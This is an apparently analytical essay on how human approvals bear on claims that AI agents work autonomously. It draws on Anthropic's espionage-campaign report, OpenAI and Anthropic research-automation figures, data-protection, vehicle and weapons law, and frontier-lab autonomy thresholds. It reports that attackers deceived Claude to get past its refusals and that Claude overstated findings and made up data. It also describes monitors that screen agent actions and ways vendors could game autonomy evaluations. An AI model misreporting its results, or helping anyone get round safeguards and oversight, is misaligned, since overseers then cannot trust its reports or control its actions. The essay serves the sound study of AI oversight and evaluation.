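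Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. This suggests that removing most permission prompts doesn't reduce output. But these customers weren't randomly assigned to auto mode, and the most productive teams may have been the first to adopt it. A pull request may also be wrong. Even a randomised comparison wouldn't show what happens when a program approves everything, because auto mode's classifier refuses some commands.

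## What happens to the claim when an approval carries a real decision?

A person who answers only five approval requests can decide most of what an agent achieves, whereas the billing developer answered forty-two and may have added nothing to the fix. This problem arises in two prominent claims about AI doing most of the work, one about a hacking campaign and the other about research inside the companies that build the models.

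### An espionage campaign with a handful of approvals

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. It targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently, while people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic says people intervened at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

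The human operators chose the targets and built the software framework that ran Claude. They misled Claude about the purpose of the work, because its training would otherwise have led it to refuse. Claude then did the reconnaissance and wrote up its findings, and the operators decided whether to move to active exploitation. Later they approved using stolen credentials to reach further systems, and made the final decisions about which data to take and keep.

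The operator approved phases of the campaign rather than individual actions. At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which Anthropic treats as proof that the model was working autonomously and not as an interactive assistant. That speed shows that nobody was reading and approving each action, but it isn't evidence about the phase approvals, because an operator could spend an hour deciding whether to proceed and leave only a gap in the record of requests.

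### What does 80 to 90% measure?

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* points out that in its full report, Anthropic says AI did 80 to 90% of the *tactical* work, but in its shorter post, it says AI did 80 to 90% of the *campaign*. This may just be loose wording, but the difference matters because choosing whom to attack is part of a campaign and isn't tactical work. The narrower claim could therefore be true even if people made every strategic decision. To support the broader claim, Anthropic would need some way to weigh the choice of a target against thousands of automated requests, and it doesn't offer one.

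Anthropic also gives times for two stretches of work. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes. If the short reviews went with the short stretches and the long with the long, people accounted for about 3 to 5% of the time. That is well below the figure of 10 to 20% of total effort, which presumably includes preparation or measures something other than time.

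Even an exact share of time wouldn't measure how important a person's decision is, because the share depends on how fast the agent works. If a person spends ten minutes deciding whether to proceed and the agent works for one hour, the person's share of the time is 14%. If a slower agent needs four hours for the same work, the person's share falls to 4%, and the slower agent counts as more autonomous even though the decision is identical.

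It would be better to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had made the choice itself:

value of the decision = P(success with the person's choice) − P(success with the agent's own choice)

Suppose the billing agent works for three hours and offers three possible fixes, only one of which handles customers who change plan mid-month. Left alone, the agent would pick the right one in 40% of runs. The developer knows the customers, takes two minutes to choose, and is right 95% of the time. Those two minutes are about 1% of the total time, and they raise the chance of success by 55 percentage points. Another developer might study the fixes for an hour and always pick the one the agent would have picked. That hour is a quarter of the total time, but it doesn't change the result.

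A test run that approves every request automatically can't measure the value of a human's decision, because automatic approval can't choose among three fixes. A tester would need a program that always picks the agent's first choice. Nobody has published such a comparison for the espionage campaign, so we don't know how much better or worse the attacks would have gone if Claude had made the operators' decisions.

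### Permission, choice of goal or error correction?

Anthropic describes what the operators decided in more detail than how they decided it. Most of the approvals fit more than one reading.

| Decision | What the operators did | What it may have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Chose which organisations to attack | A choice of goal |
| Move to exploitation | Reviewed Claude's findings and recommendations, then approved | Only permission if they accepted every recommendation, or selection if they turned some down |
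| Stolen credentials | Reviewed them and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems | Permission, or correction if they removed credentials that didn't work |
| Data to take and keep | Reviewed Claude's findings and approved the final selection | A choice of goal, or only permission if they accepted Claude's sorting unchanged |

The choice of targets is the clearest case of a real decision, but it doesn't obviously count against autonomy. Somebody sets the goal of nearly every task, as the billing company did when it told its agent which bug to fix. If the task was to break into one named organisation, the operators chose the target before the task began, so their choice wasn't an intervention. If the task was to run an espionage campaign, choosing the targets was a central part of the task, and people did it. The run claim is therefore false for the campaign as a whole, though it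 may be true for the hours of work between two approvals.

The decision about which files to take is harder to classify. Their value depended on what the group's sponsor wanted to know, which Claude could only infer from its instructions. But Claude had already sorted the data by intelligence value, and the operators may have accepted its list unchanged.

Anthropic gives more evidence that people were needed to correct errors. It found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. For example, Claude claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic concludes that the group had to validate all claimed results carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If the operators validated results at the approval gates, those approvals were a large contribution.

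Two to ten minutes, though, seems too short for anyone to carefully validate up to four hours of work. The operators may have validated results at some other time, used software, or checked less carefully than Anthropic supposes. Claude tested some of its findings, but those tests evidently didn't catch everything. Anthropic doesn't identify who or what did the remaining validation.

It also doesn't report how often the operators refused, edited or commented on what Claude proposed. If they turned down its recommendations as often as ordinary Claude Code users turn down plans, they were steering the campaign, but if they always said yes, they were mostly giving permission. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, so it would have missed any discussion among the operators or checking they did with other tools.

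This gap affects how worrying the campaign is. Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups with fewer resources may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. That is easier to believe if the approvals only gave permission, since anyone can do that. But Anthropic describes this group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. If its members used their expertise to judge which of Claude's findings to trust, beginners who approved everything might have wasted their time on false leads. We can't tell which of these is true from one campaign run by professionals.

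An AI agent could seriously increase the scale of a campaign even if every approval took expert judgement. An operator who spends ten minutes on each four-hour stretch of work could in principle keep up with about 24 such stretches at once. Some people might argue that this reduction in labour matters more than who made the decisions. I think they would be right about the danger, but the reduction doesn't make the campaign autonomous.

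### What the critics said

PC Gamer quotes two security specialists who doubted Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, said he would like to see logs. He also asked why the models give attackers what they want "90% of the time" when other users get flattery, stonewalling and nonsense.

His request for logs is the stronger point, because a log of the operators' messages would show whether they simply said yes, corrected the agent or gave it a new target. That would answer much of what the table leaves open. His question about the 90% seems to treat the figure as a success rate, but Anthropic meant it as a share of the work. Most of the roughly 30 intrusion attempts failed, so the attackers often didn't get what they wanted either.

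Bob Rudis, a vice president at the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, objected that the campaign "doesn't expand the threat model in a meaningful way" and mostly demonstrates trends specialists already knew about. He accepted that AI speeds things up for a tiny fraction of attackers and probably lowers their labour costs. He is criticising the campaign's importance, which is compatible with Claude having done most of the labour. In the remarks PC Gamer quotes, neither critic disputes that people kept the main decisions.

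### OpenAI's research intern

AI companies describe their own research in similar terms. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It means a system that does clearly specified research work "under human direction", including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, choose which ideas and results to follow up, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system.

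The words "under human direction" make this a more modest claim than the name suggests. Evidence that researchers step in is consistent with the definition, just as a human intern is still an intern when a supervisor corrects an experiment. The same evidence would contradict a headline claiming that OpenAI had automated its researchers.

OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

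A task can involve human intervention without needing it. A researcher may correct an agent that was about to correct itself, or answer a question the agent could have settled alone. OpenAI writes that agents still require significant human steering to succeed, especially on more complex tasks, so at least some of the interventions were probably needed. But it doesn't define "intervention", which could mean anything from simply approving a step to rewriting an experiment.

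Of 100 successful tasks of this length, all 100 might still have succeeded without a human if every intervention was a bare approval, since a program could have given the same answers, but fewer than 50 would have if every intervention was a correction the agent needed. The figure also covers only tasks of up to one working day, while the definition of the research intern extends to tasks of a few days. Longer tasks probably involve more steering, since OpenAI finds that the need for it grows with complexity.

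By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Agents therefore accounted for 76% of the workdays, but that share, like the 80 to 90% in the espionage campaign, doesn't measure how much the human decisions mattered. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced, so people presumably did most of the planning, and one good decision about what to study can save months of work. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. If so, people's share of the hours could shrink while each decision they still make matters more.

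### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Eleven days later, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as one of several measurements that would let the public follow AI development. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* gives the definitions most relevant here.

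| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI isn't involved |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Given a high-level prompt, AI can do most of the task, and a human supervises |
| AL5 | AI works fully autonomously, from identifying the problem to deploying the solution |

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5, so over 64% was at AL3, where people direct the work closely. "Leads" therefore describes supervised work, in which the supervisor may still make important decisions. Readers of a headline saying that Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research could easily assume that nobody else is in charge of that work.

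Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Even an impartial rater would have trouble with such records, since a supervisor could write "looks good" with or without studying the experiment. The records may also omit the most useful interventions, such as a colleague mentioning over lunch that the experiment has a flaw.

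The two companies also describe human involvement differently. OpenAI counts interventions within a task and lists the decisions people keep. Anthropic's index rates how much of a task Claude carries out and how closely a person directs it. The same task could be rated AL4 on Anthropic's scale and still include two interventions by OpenAI's count, because someone who supervises from a distance can still step in. Comparing the 26% with OpenAI's "over half" therefore doesn't show which company's agents are more autonomous.

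Supervision in the index also differs from the monitoring that Anthropic reports alongside it. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that around 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An online monitor checks each of their actions before execution, usually within seconds. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Another system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human.

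These checks screen for dangerous behaviour, and for almost every action, software decides whether to let it run. They don't show whether the supervisor of a research task chose the experiment, corrected the analysis or only approved the result. Researchers may also look at the work of the agents they use, so people may review more than the 50 cases a week.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside review based on extensive access to the company, gives some support to the view that people still do more than approve. METR heard that research at Anthropic advances mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR also saw signs that autonomous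 contributions would soon play a larger role.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration. It considers both estimates very uncertain. If they are roughly right, AI can speed up research a great deal while people keep making the decisions, so faster research at a laboratory isn't evidence that its researchers now approve AI's work automatically.

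Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them by saying the details could help others go faster. He reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

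### When is an approval a contribution?

An approval contributes to the result when the person selects among options, adds knowledge, corrects an error or chooses a goal. A single answer can do several of these. If the billing developer replies "Yes, but use the second fix, because our contracts round each item", the developer both selects an option and adds knowledge.

An approval can select among options, which is easy to see when the agent presents a list but harder when the options are separate runs. Suppose the billing agent succeeds 45% of the time, and the developer runs it five times and approves the release of one fix. If the runs are independent and the developer can recognise a working fix, the chance of having at least one to release is 1 − 0.55^5, or about 95%. The developer's choice has more than doubled the success rate, but the log of the successful run alone wouldn't reveal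 it, because that log may contain only bare approvals.

This could easily happen in research. OpenAI reports that more of its researchers now run four or more agents at once, and that people judge which results to pursue. It could also have happened in the espionage campaign, if the operators looked at what Claude had found in several organisations and pursued only the most promising.

An answer adds knowledge when it contains a fact or preference the agent didn't have. The rounding rule contributed to the run wherever it came from, but it casts doubt on the agent's ability only if the agent could have found it in the files.

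Refusals and edits are the obvious corrections, but an approval can include one too. The developer might approve a release after removing one of its three changes, or accept a report after crossing out a false finding. A log that records only "approved" would not show either correction. A check that finds no mistake doesn't change the code, but it gives the developer a better reason to trust the fix, which has some value to the company.

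**Choice of goal.** A person chooses a goal by deciding what the agent should try to achieve next, or what would count as success. Tests of research ability often leave this decision out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. But somebody had already decided that the question was worth asking, so the test can't show whether a model would have chosen a good one.

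Choosing goals is also the easiest contribution to hide, because whether a choice counts as an intervention depends on where the task begins. If a researcher asks an agent to spend a week improving a training method and redirects it every few hours, the log will show about twenty interventions. It could show none if the researcher instead splits the week into twenty tasks, each with its own high-level prompt.

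## How does the law treat a human who only signs off?

Well before coding agents existed, lawmakers had to consider people who approve everything. If a law restricts what machines may decide, a company can try to escape it by having an employee click "approve" at the end. Under some laws, the test is what the person does, while others require only that someone be present and able to step in. A developer who gives forty-two bare approvals without reading anything can therefore count as a human decision-maker under one law but not under another.

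### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In practice, this works as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes the right. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

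Fixing a billing bug isn't a decision about a person, so Article 22 doesn't apply. But suppose the agent then proposes cancelling the contracts of customers who underpaid, and the developer approves each cancellation. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) list cancelling a contract as an example of a legal effect. The company has a reason to insist that the developer made the decisions, because Article 22 would then not apply.

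The Working Party, an advisory body of European data protection regulators, warned in its guidelines that a company can't avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies the machine's output "without any actual influence on the result", the decision is still solely automated. For the involvement to count, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

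The guidelines distinguish between two developers whom the rubber-stamp argument treats alike. One reads each customer's file and agrees with every cancellation, while the other clicks through them. Only the careful developer's review counts as human involvement, even though a program that always says yes would have cancelled the same contracts as either. If "actual influence on the result" meant changing the result, every justified agreement would become an automated decision. The Working Party's example requires only that a person reviews the machine's recommendation and takes other factors into account.

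The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took a similar view in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted companies to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. Those reviewers' decisions may count as solely automated. On this view, a very high approval rate is a reason to investigate, but reviewers can still provide evidence that they really checked the output.

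### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

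The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. SCHUFA's scores were plainly automated. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the consumer's score is too low. The CJEU concluded that where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself a decision, even though a bank formally makes its own decision later.

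The judges worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain how it reached the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't know.

According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, it is less clear that a score can be a decision, and the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The judgment sets no numerical threshold for how "strongly" a lender must draw on the score. A bank that seriously weighs the score against other evidence might fall outside the ruling.

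The judgment suggests that the agent's proposal to cancel a contract at the billing company could be the real decision if the developer draws strongly on it. As with permission prompts, a high approval rate alone wouldn't prove this. But if the developer also approved proposals to cancel the contracts of customers who had paid in full, the agent would effectively be making the decisions.

### What counts as meaningful involvement?

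The UK has since added a test of meaningful human involvement to its own version of the GDPR. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The section, fully in force since 5 February 2026, also relaxes the old prohibition on solely automated decisions. Companies can now make most such decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data.

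The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), gives criteria for meaningful involvement. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training to understand the system and its limits
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

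The ICO expects this for every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. It also wants a record of how the person was involved. The criteria may change, since the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as a draft for consultation.

Two of the ICO's examples bear on permission rules for agents. In the first, designing an automated system doesn't count as involvement in its decisions, because the design happens long before them. In the second, a business decides which payment cards to accept and software applies the rule, and the ICO says a human made the decision. A developer who lets an agent run `npm test` without asking for approval is in a similar position to that business. A developer who lets it run any Python script has decided much less, because the agent will choose what the scripts do.

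The ICO also found rubber-stamping in recruitment. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers believed their automated tools only supported decisions, since managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. In its case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager looks mainly at the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button each time.

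One hiring process can therefore involve a human meaningfully for the candidates who succeed but not for those who fail. Similarly, in a single run of the billing agent, the developer might study the plan for ten minutes and then approve forty commands unread, so neither "meaningfully reviewed" nor "merely signed off" would describe the whole run.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models, also uses the word "meaningful". The California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis explains that such a risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One kind of incident is a model carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

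Because the three are joined by "or", any one of them seems enough to take an incident out of this category. The operators in the espionage campaign chose targets and approved each phase. If a similar campaign had caused a billion dollars of damage, that supervision would probably have kept it outside this part of the definition, even though AI did most of the tactical work. The bill doesn't define "meaningful", so it's unclear whether a few bare approvals would be enough.

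### An opportunity to refuse

The UK Act requires meaningful human involvement from ordinary companies, but the same section sets a different test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision".

The billing developer had forty-two such opportunities. If an intelligence agency used the same agent to make decisions about people, and an officer approved each one without reading it, the decisions wouldn't be entirely automated. If an ordinary company did the same, the decisions would probably be solely automated. Parliament replaced "solely" with "entirely" in the intelligence rules, so the difference looks deliberate.

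Checking whether a person had the opportunity to refuse is much easier than checking whether they were meaningfully involved. An inspector can see from the software whether there is a refuse button, but needs evidence about the person to know whether they considered using it. However, an agency can pass a test for opportunity alone by giving the job to someone who never refuses.

### Watching a self-driving car

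Under section 1 of the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A safety driver who watches the road, ready to brake, therefore makes the journey non-autonomous even if they never touch the controls.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a "user-in-charge", meaning someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but isn't controlling it while an authorised self-driving feature is on. With some exceptions, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* reported that these rules were not yet in force.

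A developer who watches the billing agent, ready to stop it, resembles a safety driver. One who answers email in the same room but is available if the agent needs help is more like a user-in-charge. The comparison is weaker for approval gates, because a safety driver can intervene but doesn't have to approve each action before the car takes it.

The Act also distinguishes what a car does on a journey from what it can do. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be *capable* of travelling autonomously, safely and legally, in the places and circumstances its makers intend. A car with a safety driver isn't travelling autonomously on that journey, but it may still be capable of doing so. Similarly, the billing agent's capability claim can be true even if its run claim is false.

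### Selecting a target

US military policy distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether an operator must select the target (Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It can find and track possible targets for the operator and steer itself to the selected one after launch. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

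The directive classes a weapon as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it, because the weapon selects the target unless someone stops it. Under the UK's rule for cars, by contrast, a journey is not autonomous if a person is monitoring the road, ready to intervene.

The directive's definitions don't depend on how much thought goes into selecting a target. If a weapon suggests a hundred targets and the operator accepts them all within minutes, the operator has arguably selected them. A critic could reply that accepting a suggestion isn't selecting. The directive deals with the quality of the decision separately, by requiring both kinds of weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

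For the billing agent, the nearest equivalent to engaging a target is releasing the fix. If the developer must accept a particular release before it happens, the agent is semi-autonomous by analogy, even if it does everything else alone. The agent is autonomous if it releases the fix unless the developer objects. On this approach, the forty permission prompts for routine commands don't affect the classification.

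### Where the tests disagree

The table applies four of these tests to the billing agent's release as if it were a decision about a person, a journey or a target.

| What the developer does | Meaningful involvement (UK companies) | Opportunity to refuse (UK intelligence services) | Monitoring (UK cars) | Selection (US weapons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves without reading | Automated | Not automated | Probably autonomous, as nobody is really watching | Semi-autonomous, if accepting counts as selecting |
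| Reads everything, ready to refuse, then approves | Not automated | Not automated | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Turns the gates off, watches and never interrupts | Probably automated, as nobody assesses the release before it happens | Not automated, if the developer could stop it in time | Not autonomous | Autonomous |

The released fix could be identical in all three rows, but the tests give different results because each is meant to prevent a different harm. A customer who loses a contract needs someone to have considered the case, and it helps little that an employee could have refused. A person who is ready to brake, however, can prevent a crash even if the car has never needed help before.

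### What carries over to tests of agents

Testers could judge each approval separately, as the ICO does with decisions. They could record who gave the approval, what that person had seen, whether they understood it, and whether they could still change the outcome. It is hard to argue that an approval reflected any judgement about the test results if the developer never opened them before approving the release. If the developer did study them, the approval may have contributed something, but testers would need to compare it with automatic approval to find out how much.

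The reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment also applies to help from humans as well as from machines. The CJEU focused on the party whose output largely determined the result rather than the party that formally decided. When the developer mentions the tax module and the agent then looks there, the agent has formally made the choice, but the developer's hint largely determined it.

The legal verdicts don't carry over to the capability claim, because that claim requires the agent to succeed, and a solely automated decision can be completely wrong. In the ICO's case study, the rejections would count as solely automated even if the tool had given red scores to the best candidates. Likewise, forty-two unread approvals could make the billing agent's work "automated" in the legal sense even if its fix charged every customer twice. The Automated Vehicles Act comes closest to the capability claim by requiring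 a car to be capable of driving safely and legally, but someone still has to test whether the car meets that requirement.

These laws assign rights, duties and liabilities, which lawmakers can change even if the technology stays the same. The Data (Use and Access) Act lets ministers declare by regulation whether human involvement is meaningful in particular kinds of case. If a regulation declared that one click was meaningful involvement, companies' legal duties would change without any agent becoming better or worse at working alone.

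The burden of proof should also differ. Under data protection law, a company benefits if its employee's approval counts as human involvement, whereas a company advertising an autonomous agent benefits if it doesn't. Regulators therefore have good reason to be suspicious of approvals that show no sign of real review, and testers should be suspicious of claims that the approver contributed nothing. When a log doesn't show whether the approver read anything, a regulator can reasonably treat the decision as automated, but a tester shouldn't assume that the agent had no help.

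## How should an autonomy threshold count approvals?

Companies that build the most capable AI models have their own safety rules that depend on human involvement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability levels for abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A model meets some of the Critical levels only if it can act without people, so its classification can depend on how evaluators count human approvals.

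### The wording of the thresholds

The table covers the parts of OpenAI's framework where human involvement could affect the finding.

| Threshold | Condition | Could bare approvals keep a model below it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Critical, first route | Finds unknown flaws in many hardened systems and develops working exploits "without human intervention" | Unclear, since an approval is an intervention on a strict reading |
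| Cybersecurity, Critical, second route | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack "given only a high level desired goal" | Probably not, since a yes adds nothing to the goal |
| Biology, Critical, one of two routes | Completes the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat "without human intervention" | Unclear, for the same reason |
| AI self-improvement, Critical, one of two routes | Improves models by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | No, since only the speed matters |
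| Long-range autonomy, an area still under research | Carries out a long series of harmful actions "without being directed by a human" | Probably not, since approving isn't directing |

These thresholds mostly concern what a model *can* do, and OpenAI aims to measure the full extent of its models' abilities. They are therefore closest to the capability claim, and an approval prompt that anyone could switch off shouldn't affect them. But it is unclear from the wording how to score a success in which an expert reviewed every approval request.

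OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first model the company had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It repeats both cybersecurity conditions, but also paraphrases them as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same paraphrase, which is looser than the threshold. Suppose an expert gives a hacking agent one useful hint, like the billing developer's comment about the tax module. The run fails both official conditions, because the hint is an intervention and goes beyond a high-level goal, but it still fits the paraphrase, because nobody guided each step.

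OpenAI based its finding on automated tests and expert-led assessments. In the expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. *Path to Astra* doesn't explain whether the experts only set up the targets and checked the results, or also suggested where to look.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. The company still used the Critical rating in November, when it gave it to a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber.

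The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants people to build AI tools but not systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The summary of his essay *Keep the Future Human* describes autonomy as "independence of action". The appendix gives a more practical definition, under which a system is strongly autonomous if it can perform many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight or intervention, or "can easily be made to" do so.

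The second part of that definition settles how to count the billing agent's permission prompts, because changing a setting is easy. The word "significant" is more open to argument. A developer who reads everything and is ready to refuse provides significant oversight, even if they never change the result, but one who approves without reading probably doesn't.

Under Aguirre's proposal, how approvals are counted could affect how strictly a system is regulated. A system strong in all three properties would need a government to approve its safety plan before training. If it were strong in only two, its developer would have to register it before training and present a safety case before deployment. The developer of a capable, general agent would therefore have a good reason to argue that the agent's approval prompts make it less autonomous.

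### If any gate defeats the finding

Under the simplest rule, an agent that has to stop for approval isn't autonomous. An inspector can check this from the settings, without asking what the approver was thinking. The rule also works fairly well for advertising, because a customer who buys an "autonomous" agent doesn't expect it to keep stopping for approval.

Counting approvals as human help works badly for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model is close to an autonomy threshold can add a prompt before every command, test the product that way, and report that the model needs a person. Users can then switch the prompts off, as most Claude Code users have already done with some of theirs. Someone who stole the model would get it without the prompts.

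OpenAI has added a monitor that can pause a task if Astra seems to be doing something unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues. If any approval gate ruled out a finding of autonomy, this safeguard could take Astra below the Critical level without making it any worse at breaking into computers.

An evaluator could count only the gates that users can't remove, such as Apple's block on simulated clicks. That would prevent the trick with the optional prompt, but a person could still approve everything at a permanent gate, which may leave the agent about as risky as one with no gate.

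### If gates don't count at all

The opposite rule is to ignore approvals. This suits a threshold for what a model can do, because the gate is usually part of the scaffold. But evaluators may then also ignore what people contributed when they gave those approvals.

A vendor could exploit this by giving the developer an "Approve" button with a comment box and logging only the button press. "Yes, but the rounding happens in the tax module" would appear in the log as an approval, as would accepting a plan after rewriting half of it or choosing the best of five fixes. The vendor could publish a log with forty-two approvals and no corrections, and claim that the agent did everything itself.

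When the threshold concerns danger, this rule errs on the side of caution. It credits the model with the expert's knowledge, so the model may be rated Critical before it could do the work alone. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. This is evidence of what the researchers and the model can do together. Attributing that ability to the model alone might lead to unnecessary restrictions, but underestimating the model could leave a dangerous one without safeguards.

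### Counting what each gate contributed

Under a third rule, a bare approval does not count unless a comparison shows that it mattered. An answer counts if it selects among options, adds knowledge, corrects an error or chooses a goal.

Aguirre does something similar when he measures the computing power behind an AI's output. If one AI's work feeds into another's, he counts the computing behind both, but he leaves out any computing that came before a person made a significant change. Under that rule, the first AI's computing would still count if a developer approved its work without altering it.

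A developer who wants to stay below a threshold can exploit this rule too, by withholding something the agent needs. If the company removed its contract rules from the agent's folder, someone would have to explain the rounding every time, and the log would show a real human contribution. The agent might still manage alone if it had the file. Evaluators should therefore give the agent whatever a determined user could easily supply.

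A vendor that wants to claim autonomy can put the human help into a very long prompt before the task starts. It can also compare too few runs with and without approvals. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 45% to 50% takes well over a thousand runs of each kind, so a vendor that does fifty of each will usually find no significant difference. It could then truthfully report that approvals had "no significant effect", although the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points. Evaluators should ask for the margin of error along with the result.

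The third rule takes more work to apply than the others, but it is the best of the three. Someone can get around the first by adding a setting and the second by changing a label. Getting around the third requires hiding help, withholding something the agent needs or running a poor experiment, and an outside evaluator might notice.

### Finding the least help an agent needs

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" that measures how much involvement an agent needs. A human or another AI stands by as the user and keeps a record of any help. The test has up to five rounds:

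1. The agent works without any help. If it reaches a set success rate on all the main tasks, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, the user starts giving approvals and rejections, the kind of involvement typical of level 4.
3. If it still falls short, the user also provides feedback and preferences, as at level 3.
4. The user becomes more involved in each later round until the agent reaches the required rate.

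The evaluators then use the records to assign a level. This is better than counting prompts because an agent can't lower its level by asking for approvals it doesn't need. If the billing agent passes the first round, its forty prompts don't affect its level.

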